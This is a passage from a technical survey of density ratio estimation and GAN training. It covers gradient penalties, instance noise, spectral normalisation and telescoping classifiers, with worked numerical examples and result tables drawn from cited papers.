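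Sauer and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, trained discriminators on the features of a fixed image classifier. They matched the best earlier FIDs up to 40 times faster, in one case cutting training from five days to less than three hours. FID also compares images by the features of a pretrained classifier, so it may favour a generator trained this way. Having people compare the images, or using features from an unrelated network, would be a useful second check.

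Features that discard information change the density ratio in a simple way. If $\varphi(x)$ are the features of $x$, the ratio of their densities is

$$r_\varphi(u)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[r(x)\mid \varphi(x)=u\big],$$

the average of the original ratio over all generated samples with the same features. Suppose the features ignore colour, and that a shape is equally common in red and in blue among the generated images. If the true ratio is 1.8 for red and 0.2 for blue, the ratio of the features is 1. The discriminator then finds nothing wrong, and the generator never learns that it produces too few red shapes. An estimator used for reweighting would give both colours a weight of 1. Before relying on such features, it is worth making a deliberate change to some real images, such as shifting their colours, and checking that the features respond.

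### Invertible features keep the ratio

Features that discard nothing leave the ratio unchanged. If $f$ is invertible and smooth, it stretches or compresses the space around $x$ by the same factor for both distributions. Both densities change by that factor, so

$$\frac{p'(f(x))}{q'(f(x))}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are the densities after the transformation. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, use this to prepare data for a ratio estimator. They train a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns complicated data into a standard normal distribution, on the two datasets together. They then pass both datasets through it and estimate the ratio from the results.

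In one test, Choi and colleagues compared two-dimensional normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3). A classifier trained on the original data estimated the log ratio poorly. Training the flow first gave the most accurate estimates. A third version, which used the flow's architecture but was trained only to classify, also gave poor estimates. They also report better results on estimating mutual information, generating chosen kinds of MNIST digit and weighting synthetic training images.

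The invertible map brings the two distributions closer together, as claimed in the paper, but only in ordinary distance. It leaves the density ratio at every point unchanged, so the KL divergence and the accuracy of the best classifier also stay the same. The paper's one-dimensional example compares normal distributions centred at $m$ and $-m$, for which logistic regression fails if every sample falls on its own side of zero. About one sample in 740 falls on the wrong side at $m=3$, and one in 3.5 million at $m=5$. A continuous invertible map of a line either keeps the order of the samples or reverses it, so samples that were separable remain separable.

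The improvement must therefore come from how the classifier learns. Training stops at finite logits, and their values depend on the scale and arrangement of the inputs. A flow can improve both, but it adds no information about a large gap. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flow does not reduce the dimension either.

### Building the ratio from one direction at a time

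Wang and colleagues lower the dimension by assuming that the ratio is approximately a product of functions of one variable:

$$r(x)\approx\prod_{k=1}^{K} f_k(a_k^\top x).$$

Each $a_k$ is a direction, and $a_k^\top x$ is the position of $x$ along it. The method, projection pursuit, chooses the directions from the data:

1. Start with an estimate of 1 everywhere.
2. Find the direction and the one-variable function that improve the estimate most when multiplied into it.
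3. Repeat until there are $K$ factors.

In the second step, $f_k$ is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as polynomials. The best weights for a given direction have an exact formula, so only the direction requires a search.

A single factor is enough for the shifted normal distributions, even at $d=1{,}000$, because their ratio changes only along the line between the two means. The log ratio between a correlated and an independent pair of normal variables contains the product $x_1x_2$, which equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, so two directions are enough for each correlated pair. Earlier dimension-reduction methods assumed that the whole ratio depends on one small set of directions, an assumption that would fail if there were many correlated pairs. Projection pursuit can keep adding factors, although a ratio with complicated interactions may need many.

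Older estimators use basis functions of all the coordinates at once. To reach accuracy $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions when the ratio has smoothness $\beta$, they need about $\epsilon^{-d/\beta}$ basis functions. At $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, that is 10 functions in two dimensions and 100,000 in ten. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two of these estimators, KLIEP and uLSIF, reproduced the pattern of the ratio in two dimensions but did much worse in ten. Wang and colleagues report that projection pursuit consistently improved results in causal inference, mutual information estimation and covariate shift.

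Searching for directions can still lead to memorisation. If there are more coordinates than samples, some direction will usually place all real samples at one value and all generated ones at another. The loss is also a version of the Pearson $\chi^2$ loss, which has no minimum on finite samples if the estimate is too flexible. Wang and colleagues penalise the basis weights, but this does not restrict the direction. For raw images, reducing the number of coordinates first would be safer.

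### GANs whose data needs grow only in proportion to dimension

Some GANs are simple enough to solve exactly, and they need far fewer samples than the minimax rates suggest. *Statistical Mechanics of Min-Max Problems* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2024) analyzes a GAN in which each real sample is a fixed vector $w^*$ multiplied by a random number, plus normal noise in every coordinate. The generator produces samples of the same form with its own vector $w$, so it has learned the distribution when $w=w^*$. The discriminator depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates.

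Ichikawa and Hukushima let the number of samples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together. With half as many generated as real samples, the mean squared error in $w$ falls in proportion to $d/n$ once $n$ is much larger than $d$. Doubling the dimension therefore requires twice the data to keep the same error, and halving the error takes twice the data in any dimension. They derive this with the replica method from physics, which is usually reliable but not rigorous.

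The number of generated samples has a surprising effect in this model. Let $r$ be the number of generated samples per real one. For $r$ up to 1, the error that remains with unlimited data is

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}}-1\right)^2.$$

The generator's error is 0 at $r=0.5$, 0.25 at $r=0.8$ and 1 at $r=1$, and above that the generator learns nothing. The objective adds up the samples instead of averaging them, so generating more also gives the generated term more weight. This is why the result seems to contradict the advice that extra generated samples are harmless. The formula is the error of a generator that has found the right direction for $w$ but the wrong length, which a badly weighted objective could produce. Ordinary GAN training averages each term separately, so a ratio of one half is not a general recommendation.

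In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) study the training of a similar GAN with several features. Each step uses one new real sample, and the learning rates are inversely proportional to the number of coordinates. They prove that, as the number of coordinates grows, the alignment between the learned and true features follows a fixed curve if we measure time as steps divided by coordinates. Reaching the same point on the curve with ten times as many coordinates therefore takes ten times as many samples.

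Even with unlimited data, a feature that is too weak compared with the noise is never learned, and one that is too strong can make training unstable. The discriminator responds only to averages of squares and products of the coordinates. It cannot distinguish a standard normal feature from one that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, since both have a mean square of 1. Bond and Doğan regard their results as hypotheses for deeper networks.

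In both models the noise fills the whole space, so given enough samples, a nearest-neighbour estimate of the intrinsic dimension would be close to the full number of coordinates. Learning is still easy because the generator already has the right form and training only has to find a few directions. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore only one kind of structure that can make data easy to learn.

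## Penalising steep discriminators and adding noise

Using features with fewer dimensions puts more samples near each point. Smoothing has a similar effect without changing the features, because it lets each sample influence the discriminator's scores over a wider neighbourhood. This lowers the random error but adds bias, as using a wider cube does in neighbour counting. We can smooth the data by adding noise, or smooth the discriminator by limiting how steeply its output changes.

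### How noise closes a gap

Suppose all the real data are at 0 and all the generated data are at 1. The KL divergence is infinite, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the discriminator gets steeper. Instance noise avoids this by adding fresh random noise to every sample, real or generated, each time the discriminator receives it. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the two points become two normal curves, with

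$$\log r(x)=\frac{1-2x}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

| Noise $\sigma$ | KL divergence (nats) | Steepness of the best logit | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 100 | one error in 3.5 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 69% |

At $\sigma=0.1$ the divergence is well above the level of about 20 nats at which classifiers often start to estimate ratios badly, but at $\sigma=0.5$ it is far below it. In more dimensions, two points a distance $a$ apart have a divergence of $a^2/(2\sigma^2)$ after the noise is added, because the noise in all other directions has the same distribution for both points and cancels. The two parallel line segments 0.01 apart, whose density ratio was zero or infinite everywhere without noise, have a divergence of only half a nat with $\sigma=0.01$.

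The noise also hides real differences. In the earlier example of a normal curve with a ripple that repeats every 0.5 units, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ leaves 46 per cent of the ripple's height, and noise with $\sigma=0.5$ leaves about one part in seven million.

With a finite dataset, instance noise turns each real sample into a small Gaussian cloud. The best possible discriminator then computes the ratio of two kernel density estimates, as Holzmann and Meister's simplest estimator does, and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood.

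A little noise therefore does not prevent memorisation. Two CIFAR-10 images might be 10 units apart, which is an average difference of about 0.18 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=0.1$, their noisy versions are 5,000 nats apart, so a flexible discriminator can still recognise each training image. Reducing the gap to 10 nats requires $\sigma=2.2$, which is enough noise to hide the pictures.

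### From noise to a gradient penalty

Drawing the noise at random is inefficient when the data have many coordinates, because the discriminator has to average over many draws. With $\sigma=0.1$, each draw moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 units in a random direction. *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) replaced the random draws with a formula for their average effect.

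Let $f$ be the logit, $D$ the score and $\gamma=\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The average of a smooth function $h$ over noisy copies of $x$ is approximately

$$h(x)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta h(x),$$

where $\Delta h$ is the sum of the second derivatives over all coordinates. The first derivatives drop out because the noise is as likely to push one way as the other. For the two terms of the GAN objective, the chain rule gives

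$$\Delta\log D=(1-D)\,\Delta f-D(1-D)\,\|\nabla f\|^2,$$
$$\Delta\log(1-D)=-D\,\Delta f-D(1-D)\,\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

At the optimal discriminator, $p_{\text{real}}(1-D)=p_{\text{gen}}D$ at every point, so the two terms with $\Delta f$ cancel when we take the averages. The same equality lets us rewrite what remains. The noise lowers the objective by about

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[(1-D)^2\|\nabla f\|^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\big[D^2\|\nabla f\|^2\big]\Big).$$

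Training with a little noise is roughly equivalent to training without noise and penalising steep logits. This equivalence depends on a cancellation that holds only near the optimum, and Roth and colleagues describe relying on it during training as a heuristic.

Roth and colleagues tested the penalty on seven normal clusters arranged in a circle on a plane in three-dimensional space, so the data have no density in that space. The unregularised GAN collapsed in every run after about 50,000 steps. With the penalty, training continued past 200,000 steps without collapse at several noise levels. They recommend leaving the penalty out of the generator's loss, because near convergence it would reward the generator for placing samples where the discriminator is steep.

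Their weights make the penalty less effective when the discriminator memorises training images. A real training image with a score of 0.99 has a weight of $(1-0.99)^2=0.0001$, so the penalty hardly affects the samples about which the discriminator is most confident. The simpler penalties that later became standard omit the weights.

### Four gradient penalties

The table lists the usual penalties, written in terms of the logit or critic output $f$. Each is added to the discriminator's loss. The point $\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)G(z)$ lies on the line segment between a random real sample $x$ and a random generated sample $G(z)$, with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

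| Penalty | Formula | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | $\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$ | Real samples |
| R2 | $\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(G(z))\rVert^2$ | Generated samples |
| One-centred | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,(\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2$ | Lines between samples |
| Zero-centred path penalty | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert^2$ | Lines between samples |

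When all scores are close to one half, both of Roth and colleagues' weights are about ¼, so using R1 and R2 together at weight $\gamma$ corresponds to adding noise with variance $4\gamma$.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced the one-centred penalty to keep the critic's slope near 1, in a method known as WGAN-GP. Earlier Wasserstein GANs clipped every weight to a fixed range, which produced overly simple critics and gradients that exploded or vanished in deep networks. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet images, counting an Inception Score above 5 as success. WGAN-GP succeeded on 189 of them, including all 42 on which a standard GAN succeeded.

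WGAN-GP applies its penalty along lines between samples because the optimal critic has slope 1 along lines that join matched pairs, which are the pairs connected when probability is moved the least total distance. But the penalty uses random pairs, and *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) gives this as one reason why WGAN-GP does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) adds that the penalty acts only at the sampled points, so it leaves large parts of the space unchecked.

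High dimensions make this worse. In 1,000 dimensions, samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 31.6 units from its centre, and this distance has a standard deviation of only 0.7. The midpoint between two such samples is only about 22.4 units from the centre, where there are practically no samples. Much of the penalty therefore constrains the discriminator in regions where neither distribution has samples.

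The centre of the penalty matters most when the generator is nearly right. Suppose the real data is at 0, the generated data is at 0.1, and the discriminator's output is a straight line. With the logistic loss and both R1 and R2 at $\gamma=0.1$, the best slope has size 0.25 and shrinks to zero as the gap closes. With the Wasserstein loss and a one-centred penalty at $\lambda=10$, the best slope has size 1.005 and falls only to 1 as the gap closes, so the generator overshoots and the discriminator has to reverse its slope.

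### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope everywhere without using any samples, whereas a gradient penalty discourages steep slopes only at certain points. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, as ReLU does, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

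Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes the usual shortcut, the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it. Each training step starts from the previous step's vector, which keeps it close to the right direction. The same source notes that gradient penalties tend to reduce the rank of the weight matrices, making them sensitive to fewer directions, whereas dividing a matrix by a constant does not change its rank.

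The limit can be much stricter than intended. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer's largest singular value is 1, but the two layers together multiply both coordinates by 0.1. The limit can also be too loose to prevent memorisation, as in Arora and colleagues' example of widely spaced samples.

Transformers need extra measures because standard attention has no overall limit on its slope, even with normalised matrices, as Li, You and Huang (2026) note in *ROAD*. An ordinary transformer collapsed when they used it as the trainable part of a discriminator. It trained successfully once they applied spectral normalisation, used a form of attention that compares only the directions of vectors, and scaled down each layer's contribution according to the depth of the network.

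### Why training can go round in circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a GAN with only two parameters. All the real data are at 0, the generator puts all its samples at $\theta$, and the discriminator's logit is $\psi x$. The solution is $\theta=\psi=0$. Near it, very small training steps with the original GAN loss follow

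$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{\psi}{2},\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=-\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

These equations describe a circle around the solution. The discriminator gets steeper as the generated point approaches 0 and is steepest at 0, so the point overshoots. The slope then gradually reverses, and the cycle repeats. If both networks take ordinary gradient steps at the same time, the circle becomes an outward spiral at any learning rate.

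R1 or R2 adds a $-\gamma\psi$ term to the second equation, which pulls the slope towards zero. The path then spirals inwards. At $\gamma=0.1$ the distance from the solution halves about every 14 units of time, and at $\gamma=1$ about every 1.4. At $\gamma=10$ the path does not rotate, but halving the distance takes about 28 units because the discriminator is now too flat to move the generator quickly. Instance noise has the same effect, and its best variance in this example is 2.

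Mescheder and colleagues proved that GANs with R1 or R2 converge more generally, even when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. The theorem assumes that:

- The generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly.
- The discriminator can detect any small departure from it.
- Training starts close enough to the solution, with small enough learning rates.

WGAN-GP does not always converge under comparable conditions if the critic takes a fixed number of steps per generator step, although Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well in practice. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training with R1 was stable, whereas the images from unregularised GANs soon lost most of their variety.

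The theorem uses the true distributions, so it does not guarantee that the discriminator generalises. Mescheder and colleagues leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

### Are penalties at the samples enough?

Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that they are not. A discriminator can be flat at every training sample and still be steep in between. For example, if a real sample is at 0, a generated one is at 0.1, and the logit is $5\cos(10\pi x)$, their scores are 0.993 and 0.007. The logit's slope is zero at both samples, so R1 and R2 are zero, but halfway between them the slope has magnitude 157.

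Thanh-Tung and colleagues instead propose a zero-centred path penalty, which does penalise this. In the example, the average squared slope along the line is about 12,300. More generally, if two samples are a distance $a$ apart and their logits differ by $b$, the average squared slope between them is at least $(b/a)^2$, so separating two close samples always incurs a large penalty.

They also object to the one-centred penalty in high dimensions. A slope of 1 lets the output change by as much as the distance between two samples, which is large when there are many coordinates. Large distances also weaken their own penalty. Two samples of standard normal noise with 3,072 coordinates are about 78 units apart. Minimising the logistic loss plus the path penalty for one such pair gives scores of 0.98 and 0.02 at $\lambda=10$, and 0.87 and 0.13 at $\lambda=100$, so the discriminator can still separate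 them confidently. Real images have more in common than samples of pure noise, so the penalty should work better on them.

The experiments favour the path penalty. On eight well-separated normal clusters, only the GAN with this penalty learned the whole distribution. On MNIST with five discriminator updates per generator update, it produced recognisable digits after 1,000 steps, while the other GANs had learned nothing after 10,000. On ImageNet, it consistently had a higher Inception Score than a GAN with zero-centred penalties at the samples, and both did much better than WGAN-GP. None of these tests directly measured the discriminator's scores on held-out photographs.

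R2 is harder to evade than the cosine example suggests, because the generator keeps producing new samples. If the next one lands at 0.05, where the slope is 157, the penalty is very large. A steep region can persist only where the generator rarely puts samples, and there it has little effect on the generator's updates. R1, however, uses the same real images in every pass through the data. R1 and R2 together can therefore limit the generator's gradients without ensuring that the discriminator scores new real images correctly.

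### R3GAN and its paired loss

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a GAN called R3GAN around both penalties. Its discriminator minimises a paired loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(f(x)-f(G(z)))}\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a random real sample and $G(z)$ a random generated one. Only the difference between the two logits matters. The generator tries to reverse that difference.

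The paired loss is meant to prevent mode dropping, in which the generator fails to produce some kinds of sample. With the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and generated data, even if they all land in one place. The paired loss compares generated samples with individual real ones, so crossing a single boundary is not enough. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this loss has no local minima where the generator has dropped modes, but they show that gradient descent may still fail to converge without a penalty.

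Under the paired loss, the optimal discriminator's logit is the log density ratio plus an arbitrary constant. The constant does not affect the generator, but to use the logit as a ratio estimate, we would first have to shift it so that the estimated ratio averages 1 over generated samples.

Huang and colleagues tested the loss on StackedMNIST, which puts a handwritten digit in each of an image's three colour channels, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. They used a classifier to count how many combinations each generator produced. The last column gives the KL divergence from the generated distribution of combinations to the real one.

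| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

Training with R1 alone failed for every value of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100. Whenever training diverged, the discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated samples. Huang and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem requires the networks to be near the solution, which they are not early in training. Citing earlier work, they attribute the explosion to the discriminator memorising real samples, which R1 cannot stop from affecting its behaviour away from those samples.

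R1 alone has also worked in other experiments, however, including Mescheder and colleagues' on ImageNet and the StyleGAN series. Huang and colleagues' own training of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 on FFHQ was stable with R1 alone. Switching to the paired loss with both penalties improved its FID only from 12.46 to 11.65. The StackedMNIST networks were small and had no normalisation layers, which may have made them more fragile.

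R3GAN's training settings also support part of Thanh-Tung and colleagues' argument. Although the two penalties made training stable, Huang and colleagues still trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and FFHQ with the image augmentation that Karras and colleagues developed against memorisation. They started with weak augmentation and increased it because the discriminator begins to overfit later in training.

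### Affordable penalties for large models

An exact gradient penalty needs two backward passes through the network. The first finds the slope at each sample, and the second finds how that slope depends on the weights. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) could not use this penalty on their 8-billion-parameter discriminator because common tools for training at that scale, such as FlashAttention and gradient checkpointing, did not support the second pass.

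They compared the output at a sample with its output at a slightly noisy copy instead. If $u$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\epsilon$ is small, then $f(x+\epsilon u)-f(x)\approx\epsilon\,u^\top\nabla f(x)$. Squaring this and averaging over $u$ gives

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{\big(f(x+\epsilon u)-f(x)\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right].$$

This takes one extra forward pass and ordinary backpropagation. One draw of $u$ gives a noisy estimate, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the true value, but averaging over a batch reduces the error. Lin and colleagues found the penalty critical for preventing collapse.

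If $\epsilon$ is too large, the difference also reflects curvature, and if it is too small, rounding error can be larger than the difference. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so a change of 0.01 in a logit of that size can disappear. The approximation is worth checking against an exact penalty on a small model first.

Published weights are easy to misread because some papers leave out the division by $\epsilon^2$. Lin, Xia and colleagues left it out and used a weight of 100, with $\epsilon=0.01$ for images and 0.1 for video, which is equivalent to weights of 0.01 and 1 on the true squared slope. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) included the division and tested weights from 0.1 to 0.5. They applied R1 and R2 to only a quarter of each batch and saw no loss of quality. But a standard transformer GAN diverged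 at every weight they tested until they added another loss that keeps each output close to its input noise.

Many recent discriminators produce a separate logit for each part of an image. A common shortcut applies R1 to the average of these logits, but this lets opposite slopes cancel. If one logit has a slope of +10 and another a slope of −10 in the same direction, their average is flat and the penalty is zero. Li and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the squared slopes, which is 200 here. To avoid a backward pass for every logit, they multiply each logit by a random sign, add the results and square the slope of the total. In the example, this gives 0 when the random signs match and 400 when they differ, so the average is the correct 200.

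If the discriminator uses a frozen feature network, penalising only the trainable part takes less compute. *OSOR* (2026) computes R1 with respect to the features instead of the pixels, which avoids backpropagating through the frozen network. However, this does not limit how much the frozen network's output changes when the image changes slightly.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

There is no standard value of $\gamma$. The final values in R3GAN's experiments ranged from 0.005 on CIFAR-10 to 15 on FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels. The final value was 0.05 on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, the same resolution as CIFAR-10.

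Part of this variation comes from image size. Doubling the width and height of images by repeating each pixel doubles all distances between them. A discriminator that gives the same scores as before then has half the slope, so $\gamma$ has to be four times as large to have the same effect. This rule is only a rough guide. From 64 to 256 pixels on FFHQ, it gives a 16-fold increase, but Huang and colleagues increased $\gamma$ 75-fold. From 32 to 64 pixels on ImageNet, it gives a fourfold increase, but they only doubled $\gamma$.

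The link to noise is no better as a guide to choosing $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of 0.005 corresponds to noise with $\sigma=0.14$, which is plausible for pixel values between −1 and 1, but a $\gamma$ of 15 corresponds to $\sigma=7.7$, which is far too large for the small-noise formula to apply.

The following results, calculated for a simple case, show the general effect. The real data is at 0, the generated data is at 1, the logit is a straight line, and the loss is the logistic loss with both R1 and R2.

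| $\gamma$ | Steepness of the logit | Score of the real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

It makes sense to start training with a strong penalty, because the distributions are furthest apart then. Huang and colleagues start the penalty at ten times its final value and reduce it gradually over the first tenth or fifth of training. Roth and colleagues reduce theirs a hundredfold over the whole of training. However, *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that a strong penalty can cause numerical explosion if the discriminator has many logits.

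If the penalty is too weak, the discriminator's slope keeps growing, often faster at generated samples than at real ones, and the loss may spike. Huang and colleagues found that the average squared slopes on real and generated samples stayed about equal when both R1 and R2 were used, so a widening difference is an early warning that the penalty is too weak. If the held-out scores indicate memorisation, augmentation is a better remedy than a stronger penalty.

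If the penalty is too strong, the discriminator's scores all stay near one half even though the generated images are visibly wrong, and the generator improves very slowly. The same scores could also mean that the generator is nearly perfect. One can tell these cases apart by freezing the generator and training a new discriminator with a tenth of the penalty. If the new discriminator separates held-out real images from new generated ones much better than the old one did, the old penalty was keeping the discriminator from learning differences that the data are sufficient to detect.

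### Fine detail still needs exponentially many samples

Smoothing at a fixed width reduces the number of samples needed by discarding detail finer than that width, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

Suppose the real samples are uniformly distributed in a unit cube. Away from the cube's edges, normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the same random error as counting neighbours in a cube of side $2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $3.5\sigma$. The table gives the number of real samples needed for the equivalent of 100 neighbours.

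| Dimension | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 560 |
| 10 | 3.2 million | 3.3 billion |
| 26 | $5\times10^{13}$ | $3\times10^{21}$ |

Halving the width of the noise multiplies the data needed by $2^d$. If the data lie on a flat surface inside a larger space, $d$ is the dimension of the surface, because noise perpendicular to the surface affects all nearby samples equally and cancels.

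A stronger gradient penalty does not always widen the neighbourhood. In Asokan and Seelamantula's formula for the best critic under the Wasserstein loss, raising the penalty's weight only scales down the whole critic, so the nearest samples dominate just as much as before.

Reducing the noise or the penalty during training lets the generator learn coarse structure first, while the discriminator is smooth, and finer structure later. But the discriminator still needs enough samples to estimate the finest detail when the noise or penalty is at its lowest.

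## Splitting a large gap into smaller ones

Adding noise brings two distributions closer together by blurring both, so a discriminator trained on noisy samples estimates the ratio of the blurred densities. That can be enough to train a generator, but not to estimate the ratio of the original densities. For that, we can leave the two distributions unchanged and put a series of intermediate distributions between them. If each neighbouring pair overlaps well, a classifier can estimate the density ratio for each pair, and the product of these ratios is the ratio of the original densities.

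### Telescoping density-ratio estimation

Rhodes and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for the density chasm. Number the distributions from $p_0$, the generated data, to $p_m$, the real data. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}=\frac{p_m(x)}{p_{m-1}(x)}\cdot\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_{m-2}(x)}\cdots\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

because every density except the first and the last cancels. The procedure has three steps:

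1. Pair real samples with generated ones at random and mix each pair, with a weight $\alpha_k$ that rises from 0 to 1 as $k$ goes from 0 to $m$. The results for one value of $k$ form dataset $k$:
$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x_{\text{gen}}+\alpha_k\,x_{\text{real}}$$
2. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring datasets.
3. To score a new point, give it to all $m$ classifiers and add up their logits.

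We need only samples from the intermediate densities, not a formula for them. The squares of the two weights add to 1, so if the real and generated data have the same variance, every weighted sum of independent samples has it too. A plain average of two independent samples would have half the variance, and a classifier could use that difference to tell neighbouring datasets apart. For discrete data, where weighted sums make no sense, Rhodes and colleagues copy some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other. Their classifiers share most layers and train together on the average of the $m$ logistic losses.

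On the one-dimensional problem with standard deviations of $10^{-6}$ and 1, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000.

### Working through a 40-nat gap

Suppose the generated data follow a standard normal distribution and the real data follow the same distribution shifted by 8.94 along one axis. The KL divergence between them is half the squared shift, or 40 nats. With equally spaced weights, $\alpha_k=k/m$, the mixtures are also normal with unit variance, and their means move by $8.94/m$ at each step. The KL divergence between neighbouring mixtures is then $40/m^2$ nats.

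| Classifiers $m$ | Gap between neighbours (nats) | Best possible accuracy on each pair | Largest logit needed at a typical real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | one error in 260,000 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 98.7% | 30 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 87% | 17.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 71% | 9.4 |

The small gaps add up to only $40/m$ nats because each one is an average over samples from its own pair of distributions. But the logits at a typical real sample add up to 40. With four classifiers, they are 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5.

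In practice we don't know the size of the gap, but we can measure each classifier's accuracy on held-out samples. If a classifier separates its pair almost perfectly, that pair needs another distribution in between. Four classifiers are probably enough here. Eight would double the training work on pairs that are already easy to estimate and add more estimates that could be wrong.

Rhodes and colleagues chose the number and spacing of the intermediate distributions by grid search. In one of their MNIST experiments, results with 5 to 30 intermediate distributions differed by at most 0.03 bits per pixel. How they mixed the images mattered more. Mixing raw pixels gave 1.33 bits per pixel, mixing the codes of an invertible model gave 1.23, and using a single classifier gave 1.48.

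The mutual-information results are the strongest evidence for the method. On the pairs of correlated normal variables where single classifiers had failed, telescoping estimated mutual information accurately up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions. The logits in this test were quadratic functions, which is the correct form for normal distributions.

A second test used pairs of grids of handwritten characters, in which each character in the second grid is the letter that follows its counterpart in the first. Only telescoping estimated the largest values, around 35 nats, correctly. The features it learned also identified the characters with more than 97 per cent accuracy. When the grids grew from four characters to nine, this accuracy fell by about 3 per cent, compared with 20 to 60 per cent for single-ratio methods.

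### Classifiers used far from their training data

The last column of the table shows a weakness. With four classifiers, the one nearest the generated data trains on samples whose log ratios average ±2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. At a typical real sample, which lies 6.7 standard deviations from the centre of the nearer training set, its logit has to be 17.5. A linear logit with the right slope extrapolates correctly, but a neural network may not. Rhodes and colleagues knew about this mismatch, but it caused no trouble in their experiments, perhaps because the classifiers shared layers.

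*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include all three inventors of telescoping, reports a case where the method failed on samples unlike those its classifiers had trained on. The experiment used two narrow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, with three intermediate distributions. Each classifier was accurate on samples like its training data, but on samples from the two original distributions the individual estimates were wrong, and so was their product.

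Their solution is to train one classifier to recognise all the distributions at once. It has an output $h_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. With equal numbers of samples per class, the best possible probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{h_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}}=\frac{p_c(x)}{\sum_j p_j(x)}.$$

Dividing this equation for the real class by the same equation for the generated class cancels both sums, which leaves

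$$h_{\text{real}}(x)-h_{\text{gen}}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

The intermediate classes don't appear in the estimated ratio, but they supply training samples in the gap between the two distributions. They don't have to form a chain. In one dimension, a single heavy-tailed distribution that covered both was enough.

The next table gives estimates of the KL divergence in nats. Shifting the means in addition to correlating the coordinates makes the gap much larger.

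| Problem | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, shifted | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 40 dimensions, same mean | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, shifted | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
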